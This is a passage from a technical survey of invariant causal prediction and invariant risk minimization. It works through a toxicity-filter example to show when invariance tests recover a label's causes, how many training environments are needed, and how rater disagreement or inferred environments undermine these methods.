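Patel gives an exact answer for labels that depend on their causes only probabilistically. The basic premise, modularity, is that the label arises from its parents in the same way in every environment. If it holds, the set of parents is invariant, and so is every larger set that contains no descendants of the label. To see why, let $R$ be any extra features that are not descendants. Then

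$$P^e(Y \mid \text{parents}, R) = P^e(Y \mid \text{parents}) = P(Y \mid \text{parents})$$

The first equality holds because non-descendants add no information about the label once we know its parents. The second holds by modularity. The parents would therefore not be the only invariant set, even with unlimited data.

Patel shows that they are the smallest one if the environments meet two further conditions:

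- **Descendant activation:** for every set that contains a descendant of the label, the distribution of the label given that set differs between at least two environments.
- **Parent activation:** the same is true of every set that lacks at least one parent.

Together with modularity, these conditions imply that the invariant sets are exactly

$$\{S : \text{parents} \subseteq S \text{ and } S \text{ contains no descendant of } Y\}$$

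The parents are then the unique smallest invariant set, because each condition rules out one kind of unwanted set. The theorem makes the missing premise of the original argument precise, but we still have to show that the environments satisfy it.

Parent activation requires a shift in a parent's distribution that remains after we account for the other features in the set. In the toxicity example, heat causes insults, and insults cause toxic labels. Suppose the developer can measure heat as well. Raters call 50% of comments in heated threads toxic and 10% of those in calm ones on sites A, B and D, so heat passes without the insult. Patel suggests that parent activation holds if each parent's distribution, given the other parents, shifts in some environment and the effects of the shift do not cancel out. Insults do become more common on site D, where they appear in 40% of comments instead of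 25%, but heat accounts for that whole shift, so heat still passes.

A site where heated threads provoke fewer insults would solve this problem. If strict moderation reduced the share of insulting comments in heated threads from 50% to 20%, raters would call $0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$ of comments in those threads toxic, and heat would fail the invariance test. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* gives a linear example with the same structure, where a non-parent replaces a parent because no environment disturbs the link between them. To identify the invariant set, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) separately requires that such exact compensation not occur.

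ICP's weaker guarantee, that every feature it reports is a parent, requires neither activation condition. It holds because ICP reports only the features common to all invariant sets, and the set of parents is one of those sets. However, ICP may report nothing. If heat is a candidate, the set containing only heat and the set containing only the insult both pass the invariance test on A, B and D. These sets have no feature in common, so ICP reports nothing, although it would report the insult if heat were not a candidate.

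### What happens with finite data

Patel checked the theory on simulated data with five environments that satisfied the conditions and eight features, three of which were parents of the label. The table shows how often each prediction held across eight random causal models.

| Prediction | 500 samples | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of parents passes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
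| Sets containing only some of the parents fail | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| The parents plus one non-descendant pass | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| A descendant fails when tested alone | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| The parents pass and every smaller set fails | 38% | 75% | 88% |

The third row shows that larger sets pass almost every time, as the theory predicts. The values in the last row are lower at small sample sizes because dozens of tests must all give the right answer.

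Recovering the parents was harder with 1,000 features, four of which were parents. Patel first screened the features for ten candidates by their association with the label, then tested sets of up to four candidates for invariance. The scores below measure the overlap between the reported features and the true parents, calculated as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

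| Method | 250 samples | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Non-parents reported per run at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest invariant set | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Features shared by all invariant sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Linear ICP | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Screening without invariance tests | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Linear IRMv1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

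Screening by association had the highest overlap at sample sizes from 250 to 2,000, and at 2,000 it reported one non-parent per run. Testing for invariance reported fewer non-parents but missed more of the parents. At 2,000 samples, linear IRMv1 reported four features in each run, and none of them was a parent.

Choosing the smallest invariant set is risky when data are scarce, because one wrongly accepted set can determine the result. At 500 samples, an average of 0.8 of the ten single-feature sets wrongly passed the invariance test, so the search often stopped at one feature. At 2,000 samples, none did. Reporting only the features shared by all invariant sets is safer. When Patel left the parents undisturbed in every environment, which violates parent activation, this method reported almost nothing, so its overlap fell from 0.41 to 0.03.

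These results depend on having a sound test, and two natural designs failed badly in Patel's trials, for different reasons. The first fits a single regression to all the data, groups examples with similar predicted labels, and compares environments within each group. It rejected the true parents in 49.3% of runs on linear data, because examples with the same predicted label can have quite different features, so grouping them this way does not make them comparable. The second, the generalised covariance measure, estimates from an example's features which environment it came from, and it rejected the parents every time. When environments differ a lot, the features almost reveal the environment, and few comparable examples remain.

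Large differences between environments therefore make invariance more informative but also harder to test. Patel's preferred design, which groups examples by the features themselves, wrongly rejected the label's parents in only 6–9% of runs. However, it failed to reject a set of the parents plus one descendant (an effect of the label) in 72% of runs.

ICP's usual test can also let an unsuitable set through, even with unlimited data. In another example from *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming*, the label is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$. The variance of $X_1$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while the variance of the copying noise is 4 and then 1. The best coefficient for predicting the label from $X_2$ is therefore 1/5 in the first environment and 4/5 in the second. With equal amounts of data, the pooled coefficient is 1/2, and the errors it leaves,

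$$Y - \tfrac{1}{2}X_2,$$

have the same distribution in both environments. The test compares only these errors, so $X_2$ passes. $X_1$ passes too, and ICP reports nothing.

### How a non-cause can pass

Even a perfect test would let some non-causes through. The table gives four reasons.

| Why the feature passes | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| No environment disturbs its link to the label | Comment length, if it is independent of the mention given toxicity | A site with a character limit |
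| It is a redundant non-descendant | The mention, tested together with the insult | Nothing, as long as the set contains every parent |
| It stands in for an unmeasured cause | Shortness as a sign of heat, on sites A and B | A change in how common the cause is |
| It is a stable effect of the label | A moderator's warning on toxic comments | A change in class proportions or in what moderators do |

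A redundant feature does no harm when the classifier's input includes every parent exactly, because the best predictor gives it no weight. When the feature vector misses some insults, the mention is no longer redundant, and whether it passes the invariance test depends on how its association with the missed insults varies across environments.

A stand-in can be stable for a long time. But as Grunenwald and colleagues point out, its relationship with the label also depends on how common the unmeasured cause is. If nobody measures heat, the share of short comments that are toxic is

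$$P^e(\text{toxic} \mid \text{short}) = 0.5 \times P^e(\text{heated} \mid \text{short}) + 0.1 \times P^e(\text{calm} \mid \text{short})$$

Heat may affect toxicity and length in the same way everywhere, but $P^e(\text{heated} \mid \text{short})$ rises as heated threads become more common. Comments in heated threads are three times as likely to be short as comments in calm ones. With these effects unchanged, 40% of short comments are toxic when half of all comments are in heated threads, 47% are toxic when 80% are in heated threads, as on site D, and 27% would be toxic if only 20% were in heated threads.

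The people and tools that record the data can produce stable associations too. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) lists annotation conventions among the regularities that can hold in every environment without reflecting the mechanism of interest. For example, if the guidelines on every site tell raters to treat capital letters as shouting, capitals will predict the label everywhere. The capitals also cause the label, because the raters decide it, but they may have little to do with whether a comment is rude.

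### Effects of the label

An effect of the label can be invariant even though changing it would leave the label as it was. Suppose moderators add a warning to 80% of toxic comments and 2% of the others on every site, and the warning becomes part of the text. With $Z$ for the warning, Bayes' rule gives

$$P^e(Y=y \mid Z=z) = \frac{P(z \mid y)\, P^e(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(z \mid y')\, P^e(y')}$$

The terms $P(z \mid y)$ describe what the moderators do, which is the same everywhere. If the class proportions $P^e(y)$ are also the same, nothing on the right-hand side depends on the environment, so the warning is invariant. Sites A and B meet this condition because 30% of comments are toxic on each.

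Label shift breaks the invariance without any change in the moderators' behaviour:

| Share of all comments that are toxic | Share of comments with a warning that are toxic |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 42% (site D) | 97% |

The same reasoning applies to a whole text in an anti-causal task such as predicting a film's genre from its description. If writers describe thrillers and romances the same way in every environment, and the genre proportions do not change, then $P(Y \mid X)$ is invariant. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the genres balanced for this reason, and they interpret IRM's success on that task as evidence only for stable class proportions. IRM can find useful predictors in such a task, but they are effects of the genre. No word in the description is a parent of the label, so the smallest invariant set is empty.

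When the proportions change, the most accurate classifier has to change too. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P^e(Y=1 \mid x)}{P^e(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P^e(Y=1)}{P^e(Y=0)}$$

Only the last factor differs between environments, so label shift multiplies the odds for every text by the same number. A developer who knows the new proportions can correct for this by adding a constant to all the log-odds. IRM cannot make that correction because it requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment. It may instead penalise words whose frequency within each genre is the same in every environment.

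In a causal task, keeping class proportions equal creates the opposite problem, because the empty set is then invariant, which violates parent activation. The parents can be identified only if the proportions vary because the parents become more or less common, as insults do on site D. The toxicity experiment kept the proportions equal, so Patel's theorem does not justify calling any feature that IRM used there a cause.

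The way Adragna and colleagues balanced the data also puts modularity in doubt. Selecting comments partly by label changes the share of insulting comments that are toxic, so insults pass the invariance test only if they have the same independence from the mention that length needs. If toxic comments about a group contain insults more often than other toxic comments do, the selection could make insults look unstable even though they are a real cause.

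### The smallest set when there is no list of features

Patel's theorem is about sets chosen from a list of named features, and an embedding has no such list. Counting the embedding's coordinates is not a substitute, because the count depends on how the features are encoded. For example, the single number $10a + b$ encodes two binary features $a$ and $b$, since each of its possible values (0, 1, 10 and 11) corresponds to one pair. Similarly, a feature that needs three coordinates before a rotation might need only one afterwards. Patel shows that the invariance of a representation depends only on the information it contains, so neither packing features together nor rotating the vector affects it.

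A better way to compare representations is by information. One is smaller than another if we can compute it from the other but not the reverse. By this definition, a representation can be smaller than the parents and still be invariant. Suppose that raters call 90% of comments with an insult toxic, 90% of those with a threat, and 10% of the rest. A representation that stores only the probability, 90% or 10%, is invariant whatever the mix of insults and threats on each site, but it does not record which of the two a comment contains. For a label with two classes, the probability of the label given its parents is always invariant under modularity, so looking for the smallest invariant representation leads towards a single score instead of a list of causes.

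Discarding information can also destroy invariance. If raters call 90% of insulting comments toxic but only 60% of sarcastic ones, a representation that merges the two groups will not be invariant when their mix changes. Invariance therefore doesn't provide a simple rule for reducing an embedding step by step. It may also be impossible to separate insults from length if the embedding mixes them in a way the classifier's last layer cannot undo.

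### Filtering by entropy

Some researchers replace the count of features with a measure of information such as entropy, which is higher the more uncertain a quantity is. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) choose the invariant predictor with the lowest entropy among those that are accurate enough.

Their motivating example has one cause that determines the label completely and one shortcut that usually agrees with it. Let the cause be an insult, present in half of all comments, and the shortcut an exclamation mark. Suppose a classifier scores each comment as

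$$\text{insult} + 0.5 \times \text{exclamation marks} - 0.75$$

and calls it toxic if the score is positive. As long as comments contain at most one exclamation mark, it makes no errors, however often the mark and the insult occur together. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss simply counts errors, and adding more environments of this kind, even infinitely many, does not rule it out. But a harmless comment with five exclamation marks scores 1.75, so the classifier calls it toxic.

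The entropy penalty removes the shortcut. If the mark agrees with the insult 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both features has 1.47 bits of entropy, while one that keeps only the insult has 1 bit and is just as accurate. Ahuja and colleagues prove this more generally for linear classification, where the penalty works even without comparing environments. They assume that the causes separate the classes with a gap, that new environments contain no new values of the causes, and that the shortcut is a linear function of the causes plus independent noise during training.

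A different example from the same work shows why penalising entropy isn't enough when the shortcut is an effect of the label. Suppose two causes behave like fair coins, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, apart from occasional random errors. The shortcut copies the label with a lower error rate. The two causes together have 2 bits of entropy, whereas the shortcut has 1 bit and predicts the label better, so a penalty on entropy alone favours the shortcut. Comparing environments can reject the shortcut if its error rate varies between them. If the error rate is stable, as with the moderators' warnings on sites A and B, neither method gives a reason to reject it.

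In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the score, which is easier to compute than its entropy. Variance is a rough substitute, since halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter without removing any information. Still, on a synthetic task with three environments, where the causes completely determined the label, adding the penalty reduced the error rate from 42% to zero for ERM and from 45% to zero for IRM. With six environments, the error rate with the penalty was 2% for ERM but 43% for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning could help in some cases where IRM with the penalty does worse than ERM with the penalty.

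Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, address spurious features that are invariant across the training environments but change in a new one, as comment length might. They penalize the entropy of the representation given the label. To prove that this removes such features, they assume that, given the label, the spurious feature has higher entropy than the true feature and the two are independent. They also assume that the learned representation is a weighted sum of the two features, and that the representation and both features have the same variance within each class.

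The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. Normal distributions with the same variance have the same entropy, so the method cannot tell the two features apart if both are normally distributed within each class. The toxicity example shows a further problem. Given the label, shortness has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the insult 0.40 bits, so the insult is less uncertain, as the proof requires. But the moderators' warning follows the label more closely and has an entropy of only 0.32 bits, so by this measure it looks more genuine than the insult.

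The experimental results were also uneven. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST in which the digit determines the label, Nguyen and colleagues' method reached 85.7% accuracy on the test environment, compared with 71.8% for IRM with the earlier entropy penalty. On the original Colored MNIST, their method reached 17.5%, and none of the methods they compared exceeded 18.4%. IRM reached 16.5%, far below its published 66.9%. For the experiment on the original dataset, the researchers had chosen the settings using only data from the training environments.

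An entropy penalty can remove a non-cause that adds nothing to the prediction. Comment length probably adds something, because it helps predict insults an embedding misses. Removing length would then lower training accuracy, so a strict accuracy requirement would keep it. With a looser requirement, the penalty would tend to remove whichever feature has the most entropy for the accuracy it adds, and that could be a cause.

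## How many environments are needed and how they must differ

Patel's two activation conditions require the environments to disturb every set of features that contains an effect of the label or lacks one of the label's causes, but they do not specify how many environments this takes. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in a simple model, IRM needs more environments than there are independent ways for the unstable features to vary. Texts vary in many ways, and a developer may have only two or three sources of labelled text.

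### A model that counts dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues use the model mentioned earlier, in which the label $y$ ($1$ or $-1$) comes before the features. The class proportions are the same in every environment, so there is no label shift. The features form two groups:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The features in $z_c$ are invariant because their mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment. The $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are environmental, so their mean and variance differ between environments. The classifier receives only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, which mixes the two groups, much as an embedding mixes information about insults and length. The function $f$ loses no information, so a suitable representation could still separate the groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data,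 so small samples cannot explain any failure they find.

The target is the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only $z_c$. When $f$ and the representation are both linear, IRM's optimum is this predictor if the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$ and the environments are not arranged in certain special ways. If $E \le d_e$ and no environment's mean is a linear combination of the others, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM selects the wrong predictor.

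*Invariant Risk Minimization* had given a larger number, $d - r + d/r$, where $d$ is the number of observed features and $r$ is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. For a 768-dimensional embedding reduced to ten dimensions, that is about 835 environments. The paper had no result for fewer environments.

### Two environments and two shortcuts

An example with two environmental features shows how a shortcut can satisfy the constraint. Suppose a toxicity filter can use a comment's shortness and its number of exclamation marks, both scaled to have variance 1 within each class. Toxic and harmless comments are equally common. On the first site the environmental mean is $(2,0)$, so toxic comments average 2 on shortness and harmless ones average $-2$, while exclamation marks have no association with toxicity. On the second site the mean is $(0,2)$, so only exclamation marks are associated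 with toxicity.

Neither feature is stable by itself. But consider their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which is the direction $p = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Its average for toxic comments is

$$p \cdot (2,0) = p \cdot (0,2) = \sqrt{2}$$

on both sites, and its variance is 1 on both. The best weight for a feature with these properties is twice the mean divided by the variance, here $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Since the best weight is the same on both sites, the combined feature satisfies IRM's constraint. It also passes the exact invariance test, because a comment with a given value has the same probability of being toxic on either site.

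The general proof requires a direction $p$ that satisfies $p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu$ in every environment, where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. Each environment adds one equation and each environmental feature adds one unknown, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than environmental features.

Suppose the filter is used on a new site where the mean is $(-2,0)$ and toxic comments tend to be long. The combined feature averages $-\sqrt{2}$ for toxic comments there, so its weight should be $-2.83$, but the filter has learned $+2.83$. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers when the data also include an invariant feature, a measure of insults with mean 1 and variance 1.

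| Features used | Accuracy on both training sites | Accuracy on the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Insults only | 84% | 84% |
| Combined shortcut only | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

The second row is an example of what Rosenfeld and colleagues call a purely environmental predictor. With equally common classes, it is more accurate in training than the optimal invariant predictor whenever $\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sigma_c$, which holds here because $\sqrt{2} > 1$. IRM would choose the classifier in the third row, and so would ERM with a linear classifier. Swapping the two shortcuts turns one site into the other, so training on equal amounts of data from both sites gives the shortcuts equal weight. The IRM penalty is already zero at the ERM solution, so adding it does not change the solution.

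A test of named features would have done better with the same two sites. Shortness alone fails because its best weight is 4 on the first site and 0 on the second, and exclamation marks fail for the same reason. The pair also fails, since the best weights are $(4,0)$ on one site and $(0,4)$ on the other. The shortcut passes under IRM only because IRM can construct a feature that was not among those named.

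### Where a third environment has to fall

Adding a third training site with mean $(3,1)$ would rule out the combined shortcut. The shortcut's average there is $2\sqrt{2}$, so its best weight is 5.66, compared with 2.83 at the first two sites. No other shortcut direction has the same average at all three sites, so only the invariant feature remains.

A third site at $(3,-1)$ would be useless. The shortcut's average there is $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, the same as before, because $(3,-1)$ lies on the straight line through $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A hundred sites on that line would rule out no more than two do. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such arrangements by requiring that no mean be a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. Means drawn at random would almost never violate this condition, but real websites could come close if one underlying difference, such as how formal the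 discussion is, changes the role of length and punctuation together.

The shortcut is harmless as long as the sites stay on the line. At $(1,1)$ the classifier that uses only the shortcut is right 92% of the time, just as in training. At $(3,1)$ its accuracy would rise to 99.8%, although its probabilities would be underconfident. It fails at $(-2,0)$ because that site lies on the other side of the origin along $p$. When there are too few environments to identify the invariant feature, the classifier's success therefore depends on where the new environment falls. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives similar simulated cases with named features, in which two environments leave two invariant sets and a well-placed third leaves one.

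The count also depends on the variances, which were all equal in this example. Take a single environmental feature with mean 2 and variance 1 on one site, and mean 3 and variance 3 on another. The two environments outnumber the one environmental dimension, so IRM ought to succeed. But consider the score

$$3 \times \text{insults} + \text{environmental feature}$$

For toxic comments, the score has mean 5 and variance 10 on the first site, and mean 6 and variance 12 on the second. Twice the mean divided by the variance is 1 on both sites, so the score passes the invariance test. It is right 94% and 96% of the time, compared with 84% for insults alone. On a third site, where the environmental feature has mean $-3$ and variance 3, it is right half the time. The theorem excludes this case through a second condition, on the variances, which Rosenfeld and colleagues describe as mild. But that condition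 can never hold with exactly $d_e + 1$ environments, so when variances differ, the safe number is $d_e + 2$.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental ones 99.8%, so ignoring the environmental features greatly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed when the environmental associations were reversed. With seven or more, it did far better. In some runs it found the invariant solution with only six, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the unwanted solution in that case is a single point, which training can easily miss. The same may be true of the solution that unequal variances allow. Training was unstable throughout, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers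 carefully tuned the penalty and the learning rate.

### Representations that are not linear

Counting equations gives the number of environments needed only when the representation is linear. For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant on nearly all the training data but behaves like ERM elsewhere.

The construction places a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that class's examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier applies the weights that ERM would have learned. With 100 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside. The IRM penalty is tiny because it shrinks with the square of that share.

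A typical example lies 10 units from its class mean. If there are five training environments and a new environment's class means are at least 44 units from all of theirs, more than 99.9% of the new examples fall outside every ball, where the predictor is identical to ERM's. If the environmental associations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

This proves only that such a contrived predictor exists, and a neural network might well learn something smoother in training. But the objective alone does not rule out the contrived predictor, and telling it apart from the real invariant predictor would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d_e$. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that training environments could solve the problem by covering the whole range of possible environments, but they argue that ERM or worst-case training would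 then do about as well as IRM.

### Measuring diversity

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, replace the number of environments with a measure of how they differ. In their linear model the label is a number, $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are invariant, and the label influences the other $d-k$ with strengths $\mu_e$ that depend on the environment. They collect the differences between environments in a matrix:

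$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top$$

If this matrix has full rank, $d-k$, every direction among the spurious features changes its relationship with the label between some pair of environments. The invariant features are then identifiable, except in rare cases where several effects cancel exactly. If the strengths are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. Since $E$ environments have at most $E-1$ independent differences, full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ environments.

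The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least, so we can also use it to tell a good third site from a nearly useless one. The table shows this eigenvalue for the two-shortcut example.

| Third site | Largest difference in a single feature | Smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$ | 3 | 2.8 |
| $(3,-0.9)$ | 3 | 0.004 |
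| $(3,-1)$ | 3 | 0 |

The site at $(3,-0.9)$ barely meets the rank condition. According to Zhou and colleagues, the amount of data required is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, so that site would need roughly 600 times as many examples as the one at $(3,1)$. The middle column would not show any difference between the three.

The largest difference in a single feature is more useful when each shortcut is a separate, known feature. Zhou and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 20 features, four of them invariant, using four environments instead of the 17 required for full rank. Raising the single-feature difference from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20% (chance) to 100%. This agrees with the comparison between IRM and named features, where a list of features reduced the number of environments needed.

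The results on images are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, going from no diversity to high diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM, but also from 54% to 76% for ERM. IRM's 7-point lead with no diversity must have come from something other than differences between environments, since the environments then contained no information about which feature was the shortcut. On a task with photographs of birds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% for IRM and from 68% to 84% for ERM, but the "high diversity" setting also weakened the shortcut itself, which would help any method.

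Even when environments differ enough for the data to identify the invariant feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues show that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can find the feature in some such cases. In their synthetic tests, trying every combination of features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient algorithm.

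### Many kinds of variation and few environments

Length, punctuation, register (how formal the language is) and topic can each relate differently to the label on a new site. If each were a single number, a linear representation could combine the four freely, and IRM would need at least five well-placed environments. But topic alone takes up far more than one dimension of an embedding. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the usual requirement of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical and describes guarantees that depend on it as weak.

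The toxicity experiment had two training environments, which differed only in how often mentions of a group coincided with toxic labels. Fifty more made the same way would still have differed only in that correlation. Adding a site with a character limit would show that length is a spurious feature. But if that site also attracts different users, with their own topics and punctuation, some combination of length, topic and punctuation may still appear invariant even though length alone does not.

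With enough data, a valid test will reject a feature whose link to the label differs between training environments. Having diverse environments guarantees nothing about a feature whose link is the same in all of them, however many there are. For example, if length predicts toxicity equally well in every environment, large differences in vocabulary or subject will not show whether length is spurious.

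Collecting sites at random is an inefficient way to find one with a character limit. If one site in twenty has a limit, the probability that five randomly chosen sites all lack one is $0.95^5 = 77\%$, and a developer would need 59 sites to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Searching specifically for a site with a limit takes much less work, but the developer must already suspect that length is a problem.

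In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) use random sampling of environments to answer a different question, without any assumption about causes. They assume that some classifier in the chosen family has reasonably low error in every environment, and ask how many environments a learner must sample to find one that does almost as well in nearly all of them. The answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, the largest number of environments for which the family contains a classifier for every possible pattern of success and failure. A classifier succeeds in an environment if its error is clearly below a fixed threshold, and fails if its error is above that threshold.

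This dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a family of classifiers is, and $\alpha$ is how much more error than the best classifier's the developer will tolerate. Linear classifiers on 768 numbers have a VC dimension of 769, so the bound is large, but Dwork and colleagues show that the dimension it bounds falls to 1 when all the environments are similar enough. Their guarantee covers nearly all environments, so a filter that relied on length could satisfy it and still fail on every site with a character limit, if such sites were rare.

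### When a new environment breaks the wanted features

Adding an environment can eliminate invariant feature sets but never create new ones, because a set must be invariant across all the environments. This is useful when the eliminated sets contain shortcuts. But people may also assign labels differently in the new environment, and then the causal features are not invariant either.

Suppose that the developer adds a site F to sites A and B. Its comments resemble those on site A, but its raters have different standards. They call 60% of insulting comments toxic instead of 90%, and 20% of the others instead of 10%. A quarter of the comments contain an insult, so the overall share of toxic comments on site F is

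$$0.25 \times 60\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 30\%$$

which is the same as on A and B. The insult now fails the invariance test, as does every other feature in the example. Only the empty set passes. IRM's best solution is to give every comment a 30% chance of being toxic, even though insults still make a toxic label three times as likely on site F.

Differences between raters are common in text data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) treats each rater as an environment. In its data, 1,481 people rated the sentiment of 59,235 sentences on a five-point scale. Four or five people rated each sentence, and they disagreed about 40% of the time. BERT predicted ratings much more accurately when its input also included information about the rater, such as age and the region where they grew up, than when it was trained on the pooled ratings. This is the opposite of an invariance method,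 because it lets the prediction depend on the environment. A developer using it must also decide whose judgement the classifier should predict.

Toxicity labels have the same problem. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) reports 8,899 raters in a dataset built from Civil Comments, and gives most comments a disagreement score between 0.4 and 0.8. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, collected 382,500 new ratings of 25,500 Civil Comments items, or 15 per comment. When different groups rate the same comments, any systematic difference in the labels comes from the raters. Such data can expose one group's bias against mentions of a minority. But if the groups are used as ordinary environments for IRM and disagree about how bad an insult has to be to count as toxic, IRM could also make the filter ignore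 insults.

Requiring invariance across all environments can also discard useful features when different groups of environments share different features. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, study a related criterion, under which features must have the same distribution in every environment given the label. They prove that adding environments can reduce but never increase how much an exactly invariant representation reveals about the label. On image benchmarks with a fixed training budget, test accuracy rose with the first few added environments and then fell. Their alternative trains several specialised components and requires each to be invariant only across the environments it serves. A feature that is reliable in half the environments can then still help in those environments, but the system has to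 recognise which environments a new text resembles.

### Predicting when the raters have changed

The changed standards on site F need not leave the developer with a constant prediction. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, require only part of the relationship between features and label to be invariant. They write the probability of a label as

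$$P^e(Y=y \mid X_S = x) = \rho_y\big(x,\ \psi^e(x)\big)$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so it can be estimated from labelled training data. The function $\psi^e$ may change, but it does not involve the label, so unlabelled texts from the new environment are enough to estimate it.

The moderators' warning from the earlier examples can play this role. Moderators add it to 80% of toxic comments and 2% of the others on every site, and a developer can learn these rates from A and B. Suppose that site F supplies comments with their warnings but no toxicity labels, and that 48.8% of its insulting comments carry a warning. If $q$ is the unknown share of insulting comments that are toxic, then

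$$0.488 = 0.80\,q + 0.02\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.488 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} = 60\%$$

The calculation recovers the standards of site F's raters from comments for which the developer has no labels. It works because the label causes the warning through a stable mechanism.

The method needs one fewer such effect than there are classes, so a two-class filter needs one. The features in $X_S$ must include anything else that influences the warning, and must not be effects of the label. Goddard and Xiang search over combinations of features to find a suitable set. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so this search would not be feasible with the coordinates of a text embedding.

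In simulations with two classes, their classifier was right about 95% of the time in the new environment, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for a method related to ICP. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions, and the causes of the label had different effects in training and test by design, so methods that assume a stable label mechanism were unlikely to do well. A more independent test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which lamps shine through polarizing filters onto sensors. The task was to infer whether a lamp's brightness was low, medium or high. The neural-network version of the method outperformed all the alternatives, whichever of the three environments was used for testing and the other two for training.

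For text, the stable effect is the difficult requirement to meet. Each site usually has its own moderators, so a site with unusual raters may well have unusual moderators too. If site F's moderators warned only half of toxic commenters, the calculation above would give the wrong answer with no sign of error.

### Environments inferred from pooled data

Some methods try to infer environment labels when a dataset has none. A common approach is to train an ordinary classifier, split the examples into those it predicts well and those it predicts poorly, and treat the two groups as environments. If the classifier relied on a shortcut, the shortcut will predict the correct label in one group and the wrong label in the other, and an invariance method can then reject it.

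Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled texts and labels cannot identify the invariant features without further assumptions. Their example has two binary features, the shape and the colour of a digit, and two environments of equal size. The table describes two processes that could have generated the data.

| How often the feature matches the label | First environment | Second environment | Pooled |
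|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process 1: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process 2: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process 2: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is invariant in the first process and colour in the second, but both produce pooled data with the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. A method that receives only the pooled data must therefore return the same answer for both processes and be wrong about one. Lin and colleagues show that a similar alternative process exists for any pooled dataset in which the spurious features are associated with the label.

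Experiments with images confirmed this. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) builds its environments from the errors of an ERM model, whereas IRM received the true environments. In each test, the non-invariant feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
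| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

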